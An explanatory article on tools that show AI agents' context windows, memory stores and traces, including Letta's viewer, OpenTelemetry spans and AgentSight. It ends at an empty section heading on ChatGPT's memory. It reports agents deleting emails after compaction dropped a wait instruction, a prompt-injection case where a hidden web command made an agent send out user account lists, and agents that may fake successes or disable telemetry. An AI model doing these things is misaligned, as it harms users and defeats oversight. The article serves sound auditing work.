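# Observability tools for the memory and context of AI agents

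## What an agent reads, remembers and uses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, read the results and act again. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and book travel, and many agents keep notes from one job to the next. An agent's actions depend on the text the model receives, which includes the user's request, standing instructions, the output of earlier tool calls and any notes the surrounding software has fetched. The user sees little of this text. Observability tools make it visible to developers, users and auditors, and some also identify which part of it led to a given action.

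### The agent loop

A language model on its own only continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole passage.

A language model becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model may answer with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, search the web or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.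 The cycle repeats until the model stops producing tool calls and writes a message to the user.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for two nights in Lisbon near a conference centre. On the first call, the model requests a hotel search. The harness runs the search and returns two hotels with free rooms. One is next to the conference centre and costs €165 a night, and the other is forty minutes away by tram and costs €110. On the second call, the model has this list in its context and has the harness book the cheaper hotel. On the third, it writes to the traveller that the booking is done. The traveller would happily have paid for the nearer hotel and wants to know why the agent chose the other.

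Each of these calls starts with a fresh context, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) points out, so the harness has to send the instructions, the request and the earlier results again every time. Apart from what training left in the model's weights, all the information the agent had about the traveller at the second call was in the text of that call, and the harness can save a copy for investigators. Developers call a structured, time-ordered record of the steps in one run a trace, and each timed step in it a span. A transcript is the readable text of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results.

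### What fills the context window

The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. The user's words are only a small part of it, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) notes. The rest includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, tool results and retrieved notes.

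*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked example that Anthropic published for developers, breaks down what filled one agent's context window. The agent had to read and compare eight review articles on organisms used in ageing research. Its context grew from 1,058 tokens at the first call to 166,043 after four articles and 335,279 by the final answer. File contents accounted for about 96.3% of the final total, the model's own prose for 1.7% and the user's task for 0.1%. He estimated these shares from character counts, so they are approximate.

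A model uses this text through attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight the other tokens in the window get as the model processes each token. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) explains that attention has to spread over everything in a crowded window, and that models recall facts from the middle of a long context less reliably than facts near the beginning or the end. A note can therefore be in the window and have no effect. The activations, the lists of numbers that represent the model's state at one layer and one token, may contain some evidence of how the model interpreted the note, but an ordinary trace does not include them, and reading them requires special tools.

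When the window grows too full, the harness has to remove something. The gentlest method replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps a record of the call, so that the agent can fetch the material again. Compaction is more drastic and replaces the older text with a summary written by a model. In a second run of the same task, He set compaction to start at 180,000 tokens. A summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced everything before it, and the next context held 5,635 tokens. He then searched the summary for six details and found all three main facts but none of the three obscure figures from the articles' appendix tables. This was a rough test, since it only looked for short strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear by accident, and He had picked the obscure figures expecting them to vanish. Still, one would expect a summary to keep the main facts and lose the obscure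 ones. Such losses can do harm. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly, given once on the first day, may survive one round of summarising and disappear by the third.

Compaction can also mislead anyone who investigates afterwards, because the full transcript still contains the eight articles even though the model that wrote the final answer received only the summary. Knowing what an agent read requires the exact text the harness sent to the model in each call.

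### How notes enter and leave a memory store

A memory store keeps information outside the context window, in files or a database, and the harness brings items into the window when the agent needs them. Du writes the arrangement as two formulas. At step *t* the agent receives an input xₜ and takes an action aₜ:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model with its prompt, Mₜ is the content of the store, R is retrieval and gₜ represents the current goals. After the action, U updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ. In the first formula, the model reads only R(Mₜ, xₜ), the part of the store that retrieval selects. Because U uses the action aₜ to update the store, one bad note can influence actions that produce more notes.

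Systems differ in who controls U and R. Some harnesses follow fixed rules, such as "delete notes after 90 days". Others let the model decide, and a few systems train the model specifically to manage its own store. Anthropic's memory tool, which He describes, takes the second approach, letting the model view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename files of notes. The developer's code carries out each command, so the developer can log it.

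Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software converts every note, and the current request, into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then returns the closest few. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes an influential early system, Generative Agents (2023), which ranked notes by a combination of recency, importance and relevance. Neither method guarantees that the right note comes back. Du observes that an agent asked "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. The standard scores for retrieval measure whether the right record came back, but not whether the agent used it correctly.

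Notes can also degrade after they are stored. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that having a model rewrite its notes can make them worse, though many systems do this after every interaction on the assumption that it is harmless. In one of the paper's experiments, agents that could keep, delete or merge their records of past episodes mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to merge. According to *Selective Forgetting*, most work on agent memory concentrates on writing and reading and neglects principled removal. Old notes therefore stay in the store and can be retrieved when a request resembles them.

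### Four questions about one booking

The traveller's agent had 40 notes in its store. One from March read "Hotel price limit: €120 a night." In September the traveller mentioned that the employer would now pay up to €180, and the agent saved this as a new note but left the March note unchanged. When the request for Lisbon arrived, the harness retrieved the three notes closest to it, which were the March limit, a preference for quiet rooms and a preference for breakfast at the hotel. The September note was about an employer's allowance and didn't contain the word "hotel". It ranked fourth, so the harness didn't retrieve it.

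At the time of the booking, the agent had stored forty notes, including both price limits. A listing of the store can show this if it covers the store's contents at that time rather than today.

The harness placed three of the forty notes in the context window, alongside the request, the instructions and the search results. A saved copy of the second call is enough to establish this. Someone who looked only at the store would find the correct limit there and might wrongly conclude that the agent had read and ignored it.

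Of the three notes, only the March limit influenced the action. A copy of the context cannot show this, because it contains all three notes with nothing to mark which one mattered. Researchers test for influence by ablation, which means removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Without the March note, the agent books the hotel next to the conference centre. Removing the note on quiet rooms or the one on breakfast does not change the booking, since both hotels offer quiet rooms and breakfast. Log-probabilities give a finer measure. If the model assigns its booking request a probability of 0.8 with the March note and 0.1 without it, the natural log-probability drops from −0.22 to −2.30, and the difference of 2.08 is a score for the note's influence. Attribution methods produce such scores for every part of the context. Ablation can miss the influence of duplicated information.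 If the harness had retrieved two notes with the same old limit, removing either one alone would have changed nothing.

The only reason for choosing the distant hotel was a limit that the traveller had already replaced, so no evidence for the choice still held in September or later.

Observability is the ability to answer questions like these from records and measurements. Without it, a failure of this sort is easy to miss. Du remarks that when a memory system retrieves the wrong record, no error message appears and the response is just slightly worse. One could ask the agent for its reasons, and it might reply that it chose a quiet hotel with breakfast. That answer would be plausible and true of the hotel, but not faithful, the term researchers use for explanations that match what influenced the model.

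### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around the easily overlooked difference between the third question and the fourth. As the paper puts it, "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". Its subject is provenance, the recorded origin and later history of a piece of information. It represents an agent run as a graph with nine kinds of link between nodes. Each node is either an artifact with content (a note, a search result, a claim) or an event (a model's reasoning step, a tool call).

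| Link | When it holds | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The second call received all three retrieved notes |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The hotel search produced the list of two hotels |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Absent: the agent saved the new limit as a separate note |
| Derive | One text is a transformation of another | The September note condenses the traveller's remark |
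| Trigger | The source caused the step to happen at all | The traveller's request set off the search |
| Depend-on | Without the source, the step would have had different details | The choice of hotel depended on the March note |
| Support | The source, taken as given, warrants a claim or a step | The search result supports the claim that a room was free |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same time | Absent if the notes carry dates: the limit was €120 in March and €180 in September |
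| Invalidate | A later item of at least equal authority makes an earlier one unusable as a reason | The September note invalidates the March note |

The last row matters more than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues test for support by asking a third party to read two texts, take the first as given and judge whether it warrants the second. Read alone, the March note passes that test, because it gives a reason to stay under €120. But the same person's later note, from September, overrides it, so the March note is an invalidated reason. A note that some hotel chain had won a design prize would be different. It might make the model more likely to choose that chain, but whether or not it was true, it would not justify anything about price or distance. An invalidated reason calls for a store that marks old notes as superseded, while a note like the one about the prize calls for a check on whether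 the agent had any good reason to act on it.

The links also require different kinds of evidence. A harness can log Use and Generate directly. Even a detailed log cannot show Depend-on, which takes replay, ablation or some other way of tracking influence. Support and invalidation require a judgement by a person or another model, and two judges will disagree unless they settle beforehand how strong a reason has to be. An agent's own statement of its sources is the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want auditable agents to record runs step by step. They recommend spending the remaining money on the means to replay those runs and on a fixed procedure for judging evidence, since logging every token would provide neither.

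In their survey of existing systems, the researchers found that every memory system offered at least partial support for recording what the agent writes and retrieves, but none fully handled conflicts between notes or checked notes against evidence. They also found no reports of systems protecting their traces from later alteration, so anyone reading a trace has to trust whoever holds it not to have changed it. The researchers chose and rated the 71 works themselves, without an independent second rater, so the ratings are a rough guide.

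## Letta's context window viewer

Displaying an agent's context window is the most direct way to find out what the agent can read. Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, released a context window viewer in January 2025. The viewer is part of the Agent Development Environment (ADE), a program for building and testing agents. Letta's *Introducing the Agent Development Environment* (2025) explains that agent software rarely showed developers an agent's memory and reasoning, so they had trouble working out why a run had gone wrong.

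### MemGPT's memory design

The viewer's layout comes from MemGPT, an earlier research system. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) likens the context window to a computer's main memory, which is fast but small, and databases outside the window to its disk. An operating system moves data between the two so that programs can work with more data than main memory holds. MemGPT does the same with text, and the language model triggers many of the moves itself through tool calls.

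MemGPT's context window starts with fixed instructions, followed by a small block that the model can rewrite, which holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The rest is a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, one database keeps every message and another keeps any text the model saves. The model gets a warning before the window is full. Once it is full, the software removes enough old messages to free perhaps half of it, then generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

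Packer and colleagues tested what such summaries lose by asking agents about specific details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly with only a summary of the conversations, and 92.5% when it could search the original messages through MemGPT. The gap would probably be smaller for questions about the main points.

### What the viewer displays

According to Letta's *Context Window Viewer*, the viewer splits the context window into six components. System instructions are the system prompt. Tool definitions give each tool's name, purpose and parameters, and take up space even if the agent never calls the tool. Memory blocks are short passages that stay in the window across model calls. Many agents start with two, one about the user and one about the agent's own role, and the agent can rewrite both.

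The external memory statistics show how many items the agent has stored outside the window, along with the most recent entries. If the travel agent with forty notes ran on Letta and stored them there, this component would show the number forty. The text of an older note would appear only after the agent had searched for it, as a tool result in the message history. The history also contains the user's messages, the agent's responses and system notifications. A running summary replaces messages that no longer fit.

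The viewer also shows how many tokens each component uses and how close the total is to the limit. Letta's *Retrieve Agent Context Window* documents a web request that returns the window's text and token counts, so a developer can save copies automatically.

### Editing a memory block

A memory block has a label, text, a size limit and sometimes a description of how the agent should use it. Letta says its software stores each block in a database and assembles the prompt from the database whenever it calls the model. Suppose the travel agent's block about the user contains the line "Hotel price limit: €120 a night." The developer sees in the viewer that the figure is out of date and changes it to €180. The next call to the model includes the new limit, and the viewer shows the changed text. The developer can also make the block read-only so that the agent can't change the limit back.

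This lets the developer run a crude ablation by sending the same request with the old limit and with the new one, then comparing the bookings. The comparison is fair only if the rest of the window is the same both times, so both runs have to start from the same conversation.

Letta's March 2026 release notes list a fix for a bug that could leave old text in the context after a memory block was edited through the API (Letta, 2026). Developers can check the assembled prompt with the command described in Letta's *Recompile Agent*, which rebuilds the system prompt and returns its text, with an option not to save any changes.

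Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code handles edits differently because it places text that rarely changes at the start of each request, so that the model provider can reuse earlier computation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's project instructions and the agent's saved notes are updated in the prompt only when a session starts or after the user clears or compacts the conversation. Someone who corrects a note mid-session may therefore be looking at a file that no longer matches what the model reads.

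### A token budget

Suppose a developer limits the travel agent's window to 16,000 tokens, and twenty messages fill it. According to Letta's *Compaction (summarization)*, the software by default summarises about the oldest 30% of messages and keeps the rest, so here it summarises six and keeps fourteen. The token counts below are invented.

| Component | Tokens before compaction | Tokens after compaction |
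|---|---:|---:|
| System instructions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tool definitions | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Memory blocks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| External memory statistics | 100 | 100 |
| Running summary | 0 | 400 |
| Message history | 10,400 | 6,000 |
| Total | 16,000 | 12,000 |

The six oldest messages came to 4,400 tokens, most of it a long list of hotels. They also included the traveller's first request: "Find me a hotel in Lisbon, but don't book until I confirm." The 400-token summary includes the city, the dates and the two best hotels, but omits the instruction not to book until the traveller confirms.

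If a summary omits an instruction to ask before booking a room, and the agent then books one without asking, a developer who opens the viewer will not see the instruction. The window looks complete because nothing in it marks the omission. The complete record is in the external store of past messages, although Letta's documentation calls the message history a complete audit trail. The agent can search that store too, but it has little reason to look for an instruction that is no longer in its context.

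### What summaries leave out

Something like this seems to have happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Yue's agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction." She also said she might have missed a leftover instruction telling the agent to be proactive, so compaction is the likely but unproven cause.

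Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Once its context had grown past 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

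Across a wider set of conversations, the compaction methods the researchers tested kept only 17% of such rules on average. A separate program that collected the user's rules and attached them to the summary raised this to over 90%. A Letta developer can get a similar effect by putting the rule in a memory block, since compaction does not change the blocks.

Summaries lose information partly because whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a long debugging session in which the agent also sees an unrelated warning. The summary covers the debugging, and then the user asks the agent to fix the warning.

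Ordinary performance tests can miss these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. Yet more frequent compaction barely changed scores for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The figures for the three rules come from only two programming tasks, and a language model judged which rules were missing.

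The paper also reports that saving the full history to a file the agent could open, much like Letta's store of past messages, did not raise task scores. When a smaller model wrote the summaries, some models scored lower on a test of reproducing research papers, while others were unaffected. Letta uses a small model for summaries by default, so developers would benefit from testing that choice with their agent's own model.

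### Sorting the context by meaning

Letta's viewer groups text by component, which hides waste within a component. In October 2025 the software firm nilenso published a tool that groups text by subject. According to nilenso's *Fight context rot with context observability*, the developer loads a saved conversation, and the tool counts the tokens in each message. A language model then splits messages longer than 500 tokens into pieces, proposes categories for the whole conversation and assigns the pieces to them. A slider shows how each category grows as the conversation goes on.

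The tool's developer tried it on a program that turns product requirements into short descriptions of work for programmers. One document appeared twice because of a typo in its label, and the duplicate text took up about 13% of the window. The program also rewrote its descriptions in full after every round of feedback, and these versions took up 41%. Letta's viewer would have counted most of this as message history, and the developer would have had to read the messages to notice the repetition. However, the tool uses a model to assign its categories, so they can change when someone rewrites the prompts behind them, while Letta's divisions follow directly from how the software builds the prompt.

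Claude Code has a simpler display, a list of categories with their token counts that appears when the user types /context. Willems (2026), in *Understanding Claude Code's /context command*, gives a sample in which 17,000 of 200,000 tokens are in use, and tool definitions account for 11,600 of those 17,000. The list is useful because the terminal leaves out much of what the model receives. In the example session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request. When the agent opens a file, the terminal shows one line and the model receives 2,400 tokens. According to the same guide, the system prompt survives compaction, and the software reloads the main project instructions from disk. Rules tied to particular files disappear until the agent reads a matching file again, which the token counts would not show.

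### Letta's tools in 2026

Letta's agents now store memory in text files under version control. In 2026 Letta made its main product Letta Code, an agent harness that can work directly on a user's computer, and announced the removal of older tools that agents used to edit memory blocks in the database. Letta's *MemFS* explains that top-level files enter the system prompt on every call, while folders with their own index stay out until the agent needs them. A file's folder now determines whether it serves as a memory block or as external memory.

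The viewer is still available. Letta's *Agent Development Environment (ADE)* lists it among the program's panels, and Letta's *Slash commands* describes one command that shows token use in the terminal and another that opens the agent in the ADE. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the newer web application adds a history of changes to the memory files, so a developer can check what a note contained on an earlier date. The terminal, by contrast, now hides system reminders and collapses the model's reasoning by default, according to Letta's *Changelog*, so someone who watches only the terminal sees less of what the model reads.

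### Does the viewer show a thought process?

The viewer displays the text available to the model, although Letta's documentation describes it as "a transparent view into the agent's thought process". The display is most informative when something is missing. If the €180 limit isn't in the window, the model can't have used it, and the developer can fix the memory.

Finding a text in the window proves much less. In one version of the inbox experiment, the first message after compaction repeated the rule against deleting emails. The agent could read the rule in all 100 sessions and still deleted emails in 13 of them. A viewer would have shown the rule in those 13 sessions, but not why the agent broke it.

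The ADE also displays the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, which is closer to a thought process. But the model produces this text the same way as its other output, and the text may not accurately reflect how the model decided what to do.

The viewer shows the context window as it is now. By the time a developer opens it, the agent may have added new results, rewritten a memory block or compacted the conversation. To explain a past decision, the developer needs a saved copy of the model call behind it, which a trace can preserve.

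## OpenTelemetry traces of agent runs

Engineers developed tracing before language models existed, for websites where one click starts work on many machines, each with its own log.

### From web requests to agent runs

Suppose a shopper pays for a book, and the web server calls a payment service, which calls a bank. With distributed tracing, the web server generates a trace identifier and passes it on, and each service attaches that identifier to the steps it records. Each recorded step is called a span and has its own identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree, which might show that the payment took nine seconds because the bank took eight.

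The application has to send the identifiers with the request. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to model providers, accepts a trace identifier and a parent span identifier as request headers. According to Cloudflare, the gateway generates a new trace identifier if the application leaves them out. The model call then appears as a separate trace, with no link to the run that made it.

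OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for such records. The database company Greptime (2026) notes that ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent. The project's generative-AI conventions add spans for agent runs and standardise the names of their attributes, the labelled values attached to a span. The table summarises the April 2026 version, from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

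| Step | Attributes without message content | Attributes the developer has to turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | System instructions, input messages |
| Model call | Provider, model, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description; call identifier | Arguments, result |
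| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source | Query, identifiers and relevance scores of the retrieved documents |

That version had no operation for memory. A developer could record a search of the memory store as a retrieval and a new note as a tool call, but another developer might record them differently.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, found no official release there by 21 August. They still had the status "Development" on 4 December, which means names can change, as Holloran notes in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026). One name seems to have changed already. The April version labels the tokens a provider writes to its cache `cache_creation`, while Holloran's guide uses `cache_write`. A chart that uses the old label would miss data recorded under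 the new one.

### What a trace omits by default

By default, a trace following these conventions does not record the text the model read or wrote. OpenTelemetry gives cost, regulation and access as reasons. Messages are often large and may contain personal data, and the engineers who watch for slow requests perhaps should not be able to read customers' conversations. Holloran adds that a tracing vendor probably controls access less strictly than a company controls access to its own database. Copies in a trace also make deletion harder, because if the traveller asks the agent to forget a note, the note's text may remain in the trace of every run that retrieved it.

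A developer who wants the text can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference to it on the span. The April version had not yet defined a format for that reference, so one company's tools may not be able to follow another's references.

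Even when a trace contains no text, its token counts show changes in the size of the context, such as the sudden drop after compaction. But OpenAI includes cached tokens in its figure for input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out and reports them separately. For a call with 12,000 input tokens, 10,000 of them from the cache, OpenAI would report 12,000 and Anthropic 2,000. A developer who charts Anthropic's figure directly could mistake a cached call for a compacted one. The OpenTelemetry conventions specify the total, so the tracing software has to add Anthropic's figures together.

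### The hotel booking as a tree of spans

The travel agent's run would produce a trace like this one, with invented times and simplified identifiers:

```
1  invoke_agent travel-agent          8.4 s
├─ 2  retrieval traveller-notes       0.1 s
├─ 3  chat travel-model               2.1 s
├─ 4  execute_tool search_hotels      1.3 s
├─ 5  chat travel-model               1.9 s
├─ 6  execute_tool book_hotel         1.6 s
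└─ 7  chat travel-model               1.4 s
```

Span 1 covers the whole run and is the parent of the other six. Span 2 records the search of the forty notes, and span 5 records the model call that chose the distant hotel. Span 6 records the tool call that carried out that choice, but the tree doesn't show that connection because spans 5 and 6 are siblings. They are linked explicitly by an identifier that appears in both the model's output and the tool's span, but the model's output is recorded only if the developer turns it on. In a run this short, the order of the spans is enough to tell which model call led to which action, but that would be harder if the agent requested several tools at once.

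| Question about the booking | Trace without content | Trace with content |
|---|---|---|
| What had the agent stored? | No answer | Only the notes it read or wrote during the run |
| What did the model read? | The number of tokens | The full text of the call, including the March limit |
| What influenced the choice? | No answer | No answer, but enough material to try an ablation |
| Did the reason still hold? | No answer | No answer, because the September note is missing |

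The trace mainly helps answer the second question, and only if the developer turned on content recording in advance. It also helps with the third, because the developer can use the saved messages and the model's name and settings to rerun span 5 without the March note. For the fourth, the developer would have to find the trace from September, when the agent saved the new limit. A list of retrieved documents would not be enough either, because the conventions ask for each document's identifier and score, and an identifier leads to the current version of a note, which someone may have edited since the run.

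### Trace export from the Claude Platform

Developers need access to the software that runs an agent to record these spans, and they may not have it if they rent a ready-made agent. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (14 October 2026) announced traces from three parts of the company's developer platform: the Messages API (through which programs call Claude models), the Claude software libraries, and Managed Agents (a service in which Anthropic runs the agent loop). The traces are probably most useful for Managed Agents, since developers can't add tracing code to software that runs on Anthropic's machines.

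*Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the feature started as a public beta and sends traces to monitoring tools developers already use. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a tracing product from the data company Databricks as a destination in November. Claude Code and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, can send their traces there if developers change the settings.

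According to Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, the exported data shows which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. Traces in Claude Code, which are in beta, connect each user prompt with the model requests and tool calls that followed, according to Anthropic's documentation. These records don't necessarily include what the model read. Claude Code removes prompts, assistant output, and tool inputs and outputs by default, as Comet's *Observability for Claude Agent SDK with Opik* explains, and a developer has to change several settings to keep them.

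Products such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix add storage, search, a display for opening each span, and tools for scoring an agent's answers. Some also come with tracing code with its own rules for what content to record. *Anthropic*, a guide from Phoenix's maker, Arize, says the company's commercial service captures the prompts, responses and tool calls of every request made through Anthropic's libraries. Whether a trace contains the context window therefore depends on both the tracing code the developer installed and the settings.

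### AgentSight and actions outside the application

When an agent runs a script, the trace typically contains one span for the tool call. The script may open files, contact servers and start other programs, but the trace doesn't show any of this unless those programs record their own spans. Programs that record spans may still not send them anywhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a developer has to supply them again in the command.

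AgentSight, an open-source tool published in August 2025, monitors agents from the operating system instead. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that agent software changes constantly, while any agent has to use the network to reach its model and the operating system to act on its machine. Their tool attaches small monitoring programs at both points using eBPF, a Linux technology for running checked code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

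The first monitor captures the agent's conversation with the model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it inside the agent's process, at the functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text. The second monitor records when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a server. It follows the agent's process and its descendants, and discards events from the rest of the machine.

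AgentSight then matches the two streams using three clues: whether an event came from a descendant of the agent's process, whether it followed a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it contains a file name, web address or command that also appeared in the response. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour and gives its confidence.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

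| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, which the paper summarises as under 3%, although two of the three tasks slowed by more than that. With three runs per condition, a difference of a third of a second in compiling could easily be due to chance. The table also omits the cost of running the second model.

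In the first case study, the researchers told an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden command. The command made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the run from the page visit to the transfer. The second model rated the run as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the task. An ordinary trace could have shown a successful build command at the same point.

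The second case was an agent that kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the second model traced it to the repeated tool error. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and a record of 3,153 events showed some of them waiting for files that others had locked. These are demonstrations on chosen cases, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks the tool would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. A company that runs thousands of harmless builds a day would need to know both.

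The paper says the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and actions, which seems too strong. Timing can mislead when an agent does several things at once, and a job that the agent schedules for the next day would run outside both the time window and the agent's family of processes. Even a correct match only links a response to an action, without showing which part of the context led to the response. For the hotel booking, AgentSight would capture the model's input, including the March limit, and a connection to the booking site, but this wouldn't show that the limit decided the choice.

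### Missing runs and shortened text

Storing every trace is expensive, so many systems keep only a sample. In OpenClaw, the program that deleted the inbox, developers can set a sampling rate from 0.0, which drops every trace, to 1.0, which keeps them all, according to its documentation. The software decides whether to keep a trace at the root span, before the agent could have made a mistake. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for this decision on a model call: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port, none of which would identify a bad booking.

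Sampling makes questions about memory especially hard to answer, because the cause and the failure often belong to different runs. If 10% of traces are kept, the chance of having both the Lisbon booking and the September conversation in which the agent saved the new limit is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Some systems wait until a run is over and keep every trace that contains an error, but that wouldn't help here because every step of the booking succeeded. OpenTelemetry recommends that tools that upload messages to separate storage do so even when the sampler drops the span, so a developer could lose most of the spans and still have the text.

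Saving the full text takes a lot of space because the harness resends the earlier messages with every call. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens, the saved calls contain *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 18 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the last call contains 36,000 tokens, but the full record contains 342,000.

OpenTelemetry allows tools to shorten messages, which may exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. Suppose the hotel search had returned fifty hotels, with the one next to the conference centre thirtieth, and the tracing software had kept only the first ten. Unless the software had marked the list as shortened, a developer would wrongly conclude that the agent never saw that hotel.

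### A stale note at step 3 and a failure at step 18

Even with a complete trace, it can be hard to work backwards from a failure to its cause. Suppose the traveller asks for a tour of several cities, which takes the agent 18 steps. At step 3 the harness retrieves the old limit of €120 a night, and at step 4 the agent writes a plan that includes it. The next cities are cheap, so the bookings succeed. At step 18 the booking tool returns an error because no hotel in the last city has a room at that price.

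The trace marks step 18 as the failure, so a developer would start there. Both steps are children of the root span, and no link connects them. A parent identifier records only which operation started another. With the message text, the developer could search for "€120" and work back from the failed request to the plan and from the plan to the note. The search would fail if the plan said "cheap hotels only", or if compaction had reworded the text in between. A match would show only where the figure appeared, so the developer would still need an ablation to confirm that it mattered.

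If the agent had found a poor room for €119, there would have been no error to start from. More generally, *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods that look for unusual patterns in logs miss many agent failures, because an agent can finish a run normally without having done the task properly.

### Protecting a trace from alteration

Investigators also have to trust that nobody, including the agent itself, changed the record. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, cite evidence that capable agents under pressure sometimes invent successes or hide failures, and argue that the platform beneath the agent should record the trace because the agent's own code can't guarantee it. Current tools only partly meet that standard. According to Anthropic's documentation, a code repository's settings can switch off a type of telemetry in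 Claude Code unless the organisation's central settings, or certain others, prevent this. An agent that could edit the repository's settings might be able to stop later recording. AgentSight is harder to avoid because it runs outside the agent, but an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could presumably shut it down.

OpenTelemetry lets a developer's code edit messages before the tracing software records them, for example to remove names and card numbers. The recorded text may therefore differ from what the model received, even when nobody has done anything improper.

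A tamper-evident trace makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. One common method gives each record a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous record's hash. Changing the March limit in the saved messages of span 5 would change that span's hash and every hash after it. If someone outside the company holds a copy of the final hash, it won't match the final hash of a rewritten run. The method can't detect whether a record was inaccurate when it was written or whether the software left out a step.

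Few agent systems seem to protect their logs, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists the scarcity of reports on such protection as one of the field's three main gaps. Wang and colleagues note that a system missing from their tables may still exist. They also advise extra caution about their conclusions on observability, where a larger share of the work has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies may protect the logs of their commercial systems without publishing a paper about it, but an outside auditor would need evidence of that protection before relying on the trace.

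## ChatGPT's Memory Sources panel

ChatGPT users can't turn on tracing or save a copy of the model's input. Since May 2026, OpenAI has given them a list of sources under each personalised answer that shows some of the stored information behind it. ChatGPT's memory began as a short list that users could read in full. It now also draws on past conversations, files and email, and no single screen shows all of it.

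### Saved notes and chat history

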